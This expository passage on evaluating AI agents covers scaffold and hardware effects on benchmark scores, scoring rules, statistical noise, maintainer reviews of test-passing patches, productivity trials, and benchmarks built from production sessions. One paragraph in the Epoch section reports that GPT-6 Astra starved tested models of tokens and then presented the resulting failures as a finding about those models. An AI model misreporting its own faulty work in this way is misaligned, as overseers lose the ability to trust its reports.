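*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 everyday work tasks, and with seven of those models on 26 more tasks involving images or other media. It ran each of the 20,454 combinations of scaffold, model and task once. On the 274 tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models. Some of that gap is chance, because the highest and lowest of seven scores from single runs would differ even if the scaffolds were equally good.

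The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 in Goose. Yao and colleagues read 261 of its runs in each. In Goose, the model made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, and 68 of them were to "read" or "read_file". OpenCode has a tool called "read", whereas in Goose models are meant to open text files through the command line, as the other models did. Qwen sometimes found another way to open the files but still didn't finish the work.

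No scaffold was best for all ten models, but matching scaffolds to models brought only a small gain. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to pick the best scaffold for each model, then compared these choices with a single shared scaffold on the remaining tasks. The average score changed by at most 0.14 points, and the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. For most models, the scaffold matters less than the Claude and GPT example suggests. But *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model, which moved them by 29.4.

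*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. With the same model, a scaffold designed for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, with accuracy two points apart. Those two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect on cost.

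Sometimes a scaffold's instructions contradict the benchmark's. AssistantBench tells agents to return nothing if they can't find an answer, but one scaffold told them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they couldn't answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

The same team also varied how much reasoning four models did before acting. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If reasoning effort had no effect, about half of the comparisons would give this result, and more if ties were common. This is good evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help these 2025 models, but weak evidence that it hurt them. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a later study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning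 nor more attempts reliably helped, partly because the agents couldn't tell which of their attempts had succeeded.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Scaffolds also change from week to week. For *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran every task twice with each release, for 3,500 runs in total. They hosted the model on their own server because an outside provider could have changed it without notice.

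The average success rate was 30.5%, and individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%. Later releases were not significantly better than earlier ones (p = 0.231), but tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, a clear trend (p < 0.0001). One release used 52% more tokens than the version from the day before and solved the same share of tasks. All the changes had passed the developers' automatic checks, because those checks tested whether the code worked and not what the agent did with it.

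Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in success rate to the releases, since two runs of the same release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. However, the disagreement on the other 12.3% is enough to give each release's average a standard error of about 2.5 points. With that much error, the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically differ by about 10 points by chance, compared with the 16 points in the study. A team that went back to an old release because it had scored 39% might well get a lower success rate, but a team concerned about cost would have good reason to check each update.

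### Memory, hardware and internet access

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six settings that differed only in computing resources. In the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources. In the loosest, there was no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

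As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40). Most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing several large software packages, which can use up a small container's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A strict memory limit therefore favours models that use less memory.

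The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The retailer's refund assistant mostly looks up orders and writes messages, so memory is unlikely to matter much for it, but a company whose coding agent runs on small machines should test the agent on those machines.

Hardware matters more when the score depends on running time. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined benchmarks in which an agent has to make software faster. They reran the human experts' solutions three times on each of four types of machine. On the SWE-fficiency benchmark, 411 of the 498 solutions met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement every time, compared with only 39 of 102 on the GSO benchmark.

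Cursor, which sells a coding agent, restricted internet access and hid the projects' history on SWE-bench Pro so that agents couldn't look up the fixes. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Infrastructure problems can remove tasks from a test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If a model passed 334 of 477 tasks, or 70%, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

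### The same results under another scoring rule

GSO and SWE-fficiency have published results for the same eight models in the OpenHands scaffold. Chen and colleagues found that the two leaderboards differed on which model was better in 9 of the 28 pairs. GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

GSO's score is the share of tasks on which the agent's code works and is at least as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup on each task by the expert's, which gives a ratio *r*, and counts any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. The score for *N* tasks is the harmonic mean of these ratios:

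score = N ÷ Σ(1/r)

Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and scores the minimum, 0.001, on the last. The 497 tasks each add 1 to the sum, and the last adds 1,000. The agent's score is 498 ÷ 1,497, or 0.33. Without that one failure, it would be 1. Under GSO's rule, the same agent would score 99.8%. In the real submissions, the worst ten tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of this sum.

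Chen and colleagues then rescored the published results without rerunning any agents. The number of disagreements fell from 9 to 6 when they applied GSO's rule to both benchmarks, but rose to 11 when they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to both. The scoring rule therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in the tasks and in how the agents performed on them.

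They also tested the rule on its own by keeping SWE-fficiency's results and raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5. A complete failure then counts only twice as much as a task on which the agent matches the expert. This changed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs. A company that installs an agent's changes automatically may want the harsher minimum of 0.001, since one bad change could bring down its website. If engineers review every change first, the milder 0.5 may be more useful.

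### Finding out what the job is

Most coding benchmarks tell the agent what to build. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 assignments in a simulated software company, where the agent has to find out much of this itself. It starts with a short handoff note and can question 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom has only part of the information. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the requirements for an assignment are spread over six colleagues on average.

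The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments (eight and seven, respectively). Part of this gap arises because an assignment counts as complete only if everything works. If an assignment had six tests and an agent had a 63% chance of passing each, independently of the others, the agent would pass all six about 6% of the time. SWE-bench also requires every test to pass, so its scores should be compared with the completion rate, not the test pass rate. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated company, because the coding tasks also differ.

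Supplying the missing information is a better way to test its effect. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. They still got something wrong in nearly every assignment. However, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in the completion rate, because with 101 assignments, the 95% confidence interval around 8% runs from about 4% to 15%.

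Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents in the study failed to follow up on questions that colleagues had put off, and 31% of the requirements that agents reported as finished failed their tests. The retailer's assistant could similarly ask a customer for a photo of the kettle, get the reply "I'll send it later", and close the case without following up. A benchmark that puts all the information in the first message can't detect this failure.

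### When a three-point lead is noise

Suppose one agent solves 390 of 500 tasks (78%) and another solves 375 (75%). If each agent had attempted its own random sample of *n* = 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.78 × 0.22/500 + 0.75 × 0.25/500) ≈ 0.027

The 95% confidence interval for the three-point lead would then run from about −2 to +8 points, so the second agent could easily be as good as the first.

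In practice, both agents attempt the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. Under the test that Liu and colleagues applied to SWE-bench Verified, this 15-task lead is statistically significant only if the agents get different results on 58 tasks or fewer. Neighbouring agents on that leaderboard typically differed on 61 tasks, and at that number the lead just misses significance.

The same agent can also get different scores on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzes 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's choice of words deterministic. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good agents would differ by three points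 or more in about 16% of single-run comparisons.

Averaging ten runs of each agent would reduce this variation by about two thirds. Only adding tasks would reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Neither would reveal an interaction between the model and the scaffold. If Li and colleagues had run Claude and GPT a hundred times in OpenHands alone, they would have measured the gap there very precisely but would not have found that GPT was far ahead in PI. To separate these effects, *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, their interaction and repeated runs. Li and Yao and their colleagues counted only one run per combination, so some of the smaller interactions they report may be due to chance.

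### A common scaffold or each developer's own

Leaderboards can run every model in the same scaffold or let each developer choose one. Models are hard to compare without a common scaffold. Before the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of its models in the same scaffold. But the same scaffold can suit one model and handicap another, as Goose did with Qwen. A common scaffold is therefore a fair test only of which model works best in that scaffold.

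Letting developers choose their own scaffolds shows what each model can do with a good one, but it also rewards developers for tuning their scaffolds to the benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that publishing scaffold details may not stop developers from picking whichever scaffold makes their model look best, while requiring everyone to use the same scaffold slows improvement in scaffolds. It suggests that benchmarks either keep a separate ranking with a fixed scaffold or test several models in several scaffolds and report how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to the results.

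A developer's own product isn't always the best scaffold for its model. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but solved five more tasks in OpenHands than in Claude Code on the third. GPT-6 Astra never did best in OpenAI's Codex. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The costs differed much more. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in a scaffold from DeepSeek, where it solved five fewer tasks.

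A company buying a finished coding agent gets the developer's scaffold with it, so it should look for results from that version of the product. The retailer, however, is building its own scaffold, which neither kind of leaderboard includes. It needs to test each model on its shortlist in that scaffold, which would add a column to the table of Claude and GPT, with one row per model. Testing three models on 100 cases, four times each, would take 1,200 conversations, or about $730 at the 61 cents that a τ-bench retail conversation cost in 2024.

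## Expert review and field trials

If the retailer runs those 1,200 conversations, an automatic grader will probably mark most of them, and the staff who handle refunds may disagree with its marks. The retailer could ask them which replies they would be willing to send. That would show whether the assistant's work is acceptable, but not whether it saves time. To measure that, the retailer would need staff to handle some requests with the assistant and others without it. Even a large time saving might not help the business if staff spent the time they saved checking refunds.

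Much of the evidence on these questions comes from software development, where projects already have people who decide which code to accept.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench counts a patch (a set of code changes) as a success if it passes the project's tests. In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a study of whether the projects would have accepted patches that passed. METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that four Claude models and GPT-5 had written for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

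The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their main code, and accepted only about 68% of them. They rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so about half of the rejected ones were close to acceptable.

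The maintainers accept 68% of the human patches, so METR scores the models relative to that rate. If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. Every human patch passes the tests, so the automated scores need no adjustment.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of the issues and that the maintainers would have accepted patches for about 23%, or a third after the adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after adjustment, though the averages imply a little over two fifths.

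### How firm the gap is

METR's adjustment is a special case of the formula for correcting a judge model's pass rate. It treats the maintainers as the judge, with a true positive rate of 0.68 and a true negative rate of 1, assuming that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 5% of bad patches, the formula would adjust the 34% to 46% instead of 50%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

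METR assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and even a random sample of this size would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. If more of the tests are too strict, as OpenAI's audits suggest, the maintainers would have accepted more patches than METR assumed, and the gap would be narrower.

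The adjusted gap varied widely by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it's impossible to tell whether their results reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's. A company can't predict how many patches its own engineers will accept by subtracting 24 points from a SWE-bench score.

### Why the maintainers said no

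Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were rejected for their quality, for example because they were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. The Decoder points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors, so taste alone doesn't explain the gap.

The models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

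These differences could matter to a company that is comparing models. METR estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person:

| Model | According to the tests | According to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
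| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' judgments. If every model had lost the same share of its successes, the tests would still have ranked them correctly. But these estimates are unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. The difference in ranking is a reason to check code quality before choosing a model, but it doesn't establish which of the five is best.

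The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, this difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

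In METR's study, each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, so it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. The study used one scaffold, and its newest model dates from 2025. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on the old code, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. They also had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR doesn't conclude that benchmarks are uninformative or that people should stop using them to compare models.

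### How much work a rejected patch needs

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects, using a basic scaffold. It passed the tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches themselves, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge, though such patches may still be useful. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had formatting problems.

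This result is less favorable than the one from March 2026, but the work was harder. The human versions of these patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, and the reviewers didn't overlook missing tests. Four passing patches are also far too few to estimate an acceptance rate.

The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four patches. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks, so starting from the agent's patch could save most of an hour if finding its faults doesn't take too long. The estimate is rough, and the researchers weren't the projects' maintainers. It still suggests that a company whose engineers finish an agent's work should measure how much time they spend on it, as well as the share of patches they accept unchanged.

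### One organisation's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) brought expert review closer to an application-level evaluation. They describe testing AI on work that their employer, Epoch AI, does regularly, using the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

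The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. These mistakes made the experiment unusable, regardless of how many other criteria it met.

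In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capability index. None met the staff standard, so leading a general index didn't mean that a model could do this organisation's work unaided.

The choice of tasks makes the results look somewhat worse for AI. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a company removes each task that AI learns to do, the score on the remaining tasks will understate how much of the company's work AI can handle.

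### Whole paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard to freelance work. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, each with instructions, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it.

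In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, which may account for some of the increase. The Decoder reports that agents could work on a project for up to 24 hours while a second agent criticised the results like a demanding client.

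Even having people judge whole projects doesn't test a specific product. An agent that succeeds on 15.8% of the projects could do well at data analysis and badly at animation, so an animation studio needs separate results for animation. Its clients may also want a particular style or ask for changes after seeing a draft. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with people, which rules out most of what the refund assistant does.

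### Does AI save people time?

Acceptable work can still take longer to produce with AI than without it. In a randomised trial from February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR researchers report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

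The best models of early 2025 could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. A manager relying on that score would probably have expected AI to save time. Developers' own impressions were also unreliable. METR was more confident in the trial's lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than in the slowdown itself. The retailer should therefore time its staff's work with the assistant as well as ask them whether it helps.

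METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

Becker and colleagues don't trust these estimates much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

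Holding back even one such task can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no saving. Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger than they measured. They also had trouble measuring time, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

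METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a design that avoids these problems. Every participant had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, so nobody could choose an easier task. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, which meant nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A company deciding whether to pay for a newer model would learn more from this kind of comparison than from comparing AI with no AI. But a single programming task can't show how much faster either model would make the retailer's refund staff.

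### From time saved to business results

Faster coding may not benefit a company if another part of the work holds it back. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI at different times, so they could compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and early adopters may have differed from other firms in other ways.

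AI raised coding productivity, but software output rose less. With AI agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass their tests.

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for coding and 30 for review, and each change takes four hours to write and two to review. The team can complete ten changes a week, because coding is the limit. If AI halves the writing time but raises the review time to two and a half hours, the team has time to write 20 changes but to review only 12. Coding is twice as fast, but output rises by only 20%. Neither a benchmark that scores the agent alone nor a trial that times only the coding can measure this smaller gain.

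### Offline scores beside live outcomes

To find out whether offline scores predict live results, a company would have to score several versions of a product offline and then compare the same versions in A/B tests with real users. METR's trials and Chen and Stratton's data measure people's work but don't match each AI system's offline score with its live result. Few such comparisons appear to have been published, although companies may have many privately.

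For customer service, Caban describes a study that compared τ-bench's simulated customers with people. Those people were acting out the benchmark's tasks and had no money of their own at stake. The study can help to judge the simulated customers, but it can't show that a higher τ-bench score leads to fewer incorrect refunds.

The retailer could gather its own evidence by recording each release's offline pass rate and the share of live requests it handled correctly. This would take time, because with five releases the correlation between the two would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with ten, about 0.63. The retailer also releases only versions that do well offline, so their scores will be close together, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. It might learn more from a small A/B test of a version that passed every payment and identity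 check but did slightly worse on tone. If customers who got that version didn't write back more often, the retailer would have some reason to relax its standard for tone.

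## Benchmarks built from real product use

Several companies have wanted an evaluation that is faster than an A/B test and closer to their own work than a public benchmark. They turn some of their production sessions, which are recorded interactions between real users and a deployed AI system, into tests they can repeat on any model. Each test keeps the substance of a user's request but adds a fixed starting point and an automatic grader. Most published examples come from coding, where the record often includes the change the user finally accepted.

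### From a merged change to a test

One task in Meta's set began when a developer told the company's coding assistant that "the power search filter is not working properly" and pointed to a file to check. Jha and colleagues describe how their pipeline, REAP, turns such a request into a test without manual checking:

1. The assistant logs which of its code the developer keeps. REAP uses the log to link the conversation to the change that reviewers approved and merged. It drops any change that came from several conversations, because one prompt might not describe all of it.
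2. REAP undoes that change in the current code and leaves everything else as it is.
3. A build service suggests tests that the changed files probably affect. REAP keeps those that passed when last run and aren't known to be unreliable.
4. REAP removes automatic template messages and prompts that identify the merged change by number, since an agent could look it up. A model also removes requests that tests can't grade, such as requests to explain some code.
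5. An agent reads each suggested test and keeps it only if it depends on the changed code.
6. REAP runs the remaining tests three times on the code without the change. The first two runs are warm-ups, because Meta's build system often fails at first for unrelated reasons. A test stays only if the last run fails and the log shows no known infrastructure error.

The order of these steps matters. In an earlier version, Meta ran the tests once before checking their relevance. Infrastructure failures then caused it to keep tests that passed even when the agent had changed nothing. Checking relevance first removed many of these tests and increased the number of tasks from 108 to 132.

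Two of the researchers checked the automatic filters by hand. They found that three of 50 prompts the model had accepted weren't testable, and three of 25 tests the agent had marked as relevant weren't relevant. These are small samples, and the two researchers initially agreed on only 70% of the tests.

### Why Meta has to renew the tasks

An evaluator can run a SWE-bench task by downloading Django's code from 2019 and installing tools from the same period. But Jha and colleagues explain why nobody can restore an old version of Meta's codebase, which is enormous, shared across projects and reliant on many internal services. The code search service follows the latest version and has only a limited history. Compilers and command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some of the indexes that the build system needs last only days or weeks. An agent working on last year's code would be searching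 a different version from the one it was editing, and might have no working compiler.

REAP avoids this by undoing one change in today's code, but that works only until later changes conflict with it. Old tasks keep dropping out, so Meta has to keep making new ones, which are also less likely to be in a model's training data. Two models tested on the same day get the same tasks, but a comparison with last year's scores would have to use only the tasks that were in both years' sets.

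Jha and colleagues warn that undoing a change can also reveal the solution to the agent, because a tool for viewing local changes may show the undone change in reverse.

### What Harvest measured

Meta ran REAP on conversations in which the developer had sent a single prompt to one assistant, and narrowed tens of thousands of candidate changes to the 132 tasks of its Harvest benchmark. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a newsletter article about the study, 47.7% of the tasks are in Hack, a language that Meta created, and 18.9% are in Python. Hack appears in neither SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, nor SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, which CAIS lists as Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

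The median change in Harvest is 39 lines long, and the median task has only one fail-to-pass test. Refactoring and new features are the most common kinds of work.

Five models attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 57.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 42.9%. Opus's lead over the next two models is less than two tasks. Jha and colleagues treat the top three as tied and advise against choosing among them based on these scores.

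Jha and colleagues also compared two scaffolds. The advanced one had about three times as many tools as the basic one, including better code navigation, and it solved more tasks. They then gave agents context files in which Meta's developers had described coding conventions and the build system. With the basic scaffold, the files raised the success rate by 6.4 points, or about eight tasks, but runs took roughly 32% longer. With the advanced scaffold, the files didn't help and sometimes slightly lowered the score. Jha and colleagues think the better tools already provided the information in the files. A team that wrote such files for an older scaffold has reason to test whether it still needs them.

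### Harvest beside public rankings

Public rankings that include some of Harvest's models partly agree with its results. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* reports scores on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of automatically collected software tasks. Opus 4.6 scores 52.9% and Sonnet 4.5 scores 47.1%, and Harvest also puts Opus 4.6 ahead. Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on Claw-Eval*, which covers an agent benchmark, shows Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tied at 66.3%. Harvest also has those two roughly level, but the Claw-Eval ranking puts Gemini 3.1 Pro far behind at 50%. In CAIS's run of SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were six points apart.

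*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) is also built from production sessions, in this case with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 57.4% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 52.1%, the reverse of their order in Harvest. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scaffolds, so both results can be correct.

Five models are too few to show much about whether public rankings predict Harvest's. The top three are tied, so Harvest has only three tiers. Six of the 120 possible orderings of five models fit those tiers, so a random ranking would agree with Harvest 5% of the time. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's large, medium and small models, and they would rank in that order on almost any test of ability. Agreement on those three therefore wouldn't mean that a public benchmark resembled Meta's work.

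Cursor makes a stronger claim for its private CursorBench, which it builds by tracing committed code back to the request that produced it. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain reports that CursorBench separates leading models more clearly than public benchmarks do, and that its rankings agree more closely with Cursor's measurements of live use. This is one of the few published comparisons between offline and live results. However, Cursor chose the live measures, describes them only in general terms, and sells its own models.

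CursorBench deliberately keeps requests short. One task, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, is an error report followed by the single word "fix". Cursor also publishes the cost per task. Gemini 4 Neon at its "High" setting scores 63.7% for $6.54, while Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting scores 61.3% for $48.11, about seven times as much. Cursor warns that small differences in scores may not be meaningful.

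### Rebuilding a whole piece of work

A developer may plan a feature in one conversation, build it in another, and ask about something unrelated in a third. When the developer saves the code, the recording software may attach all three conversations to it. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* with a pipeline called SessionFarmer. It groups saved versions that are close in time and share a conversation. A language model then removes unrelated conversations and divides the rest into "work episodes", each with one goal.

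SessionFarmer writes one complete task description from each episode, leaving out requirements that the developer later withdrew. In 87.6% of tasks, the description depends on something the developer said after the opening message. For 34 tasks that spanned several sessions, Lu and colleagues compared descriptions written from different amounts of the episode. Those written from the opening message covered 26% of the requirements, those from the first session 54%, and those from the full episode 75%.

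Many episodes came with no usable tests, and 57.9% of the developers' changes touched no test files, so SessionFarmer writes its own tests. A model makes faulty versions of the developer's solution, each breaking one requirement, and the tests must reject all of them. Another agent then attempts the task without seeing the solution, and SessionFarmer revises the tests if they appear to have graded the attempt incorrectly.

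The revised tests still misjudge many solutions. Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks whose tests had changed in the last step, using GPT-6 Astra to decide which solutions were correct. The revised tests rejected 34% of the correct solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, down from 68% before the change, but accepted 24.3% of its incorrect ones, up from 8.1%. These tasks had needed revision, so their error rates may not apply to the rest.

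The public version, CropChat, has 242 tasks from 61 projects in 14 programming languages. A solution must pass the tests and satisfy a judge model that checks code quality. Lu and colleagues tried four models in three scaffolds, with three runs of each combination. Kimi K3 in Codex had the best result, 39.3%, and the same model scored 30.9% in PI.

Each combination of task, model and scaffold was run three times, and in 22.8% of combinations some runs passed and others failed. Kimi K3 in Codex solved 57.3% of the tasks in at least one run but only 23.8% in all three.

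Lu and colleagues also made 56 tasks from a private ByteDance codebase. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed half of the tasks and accepted nearly all the episode boundaries and every task description they reached, but they didn't review the tests. On these private tasks, the quality judge rejected 12.6% of solutions that had passed the tests, compared with 2.1% on CropChat. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the tests in 21.4% of runs in both Codex and OpenCode, but after the quality check its scores were 20.8% in Codex and 15.5% in OpenCode. The gap is only nine runs out of 168, but it is consistent with the maintainers' reviews in METR's study.

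SessionFarmer merges the conversation into one request, while *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the back-and-forth for 109 tasks. A language model plays the original user and sends that user's corrections or new requirements when the agent's work calls for them. Each explicit correction counts as 1 and each hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections by this count, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17.

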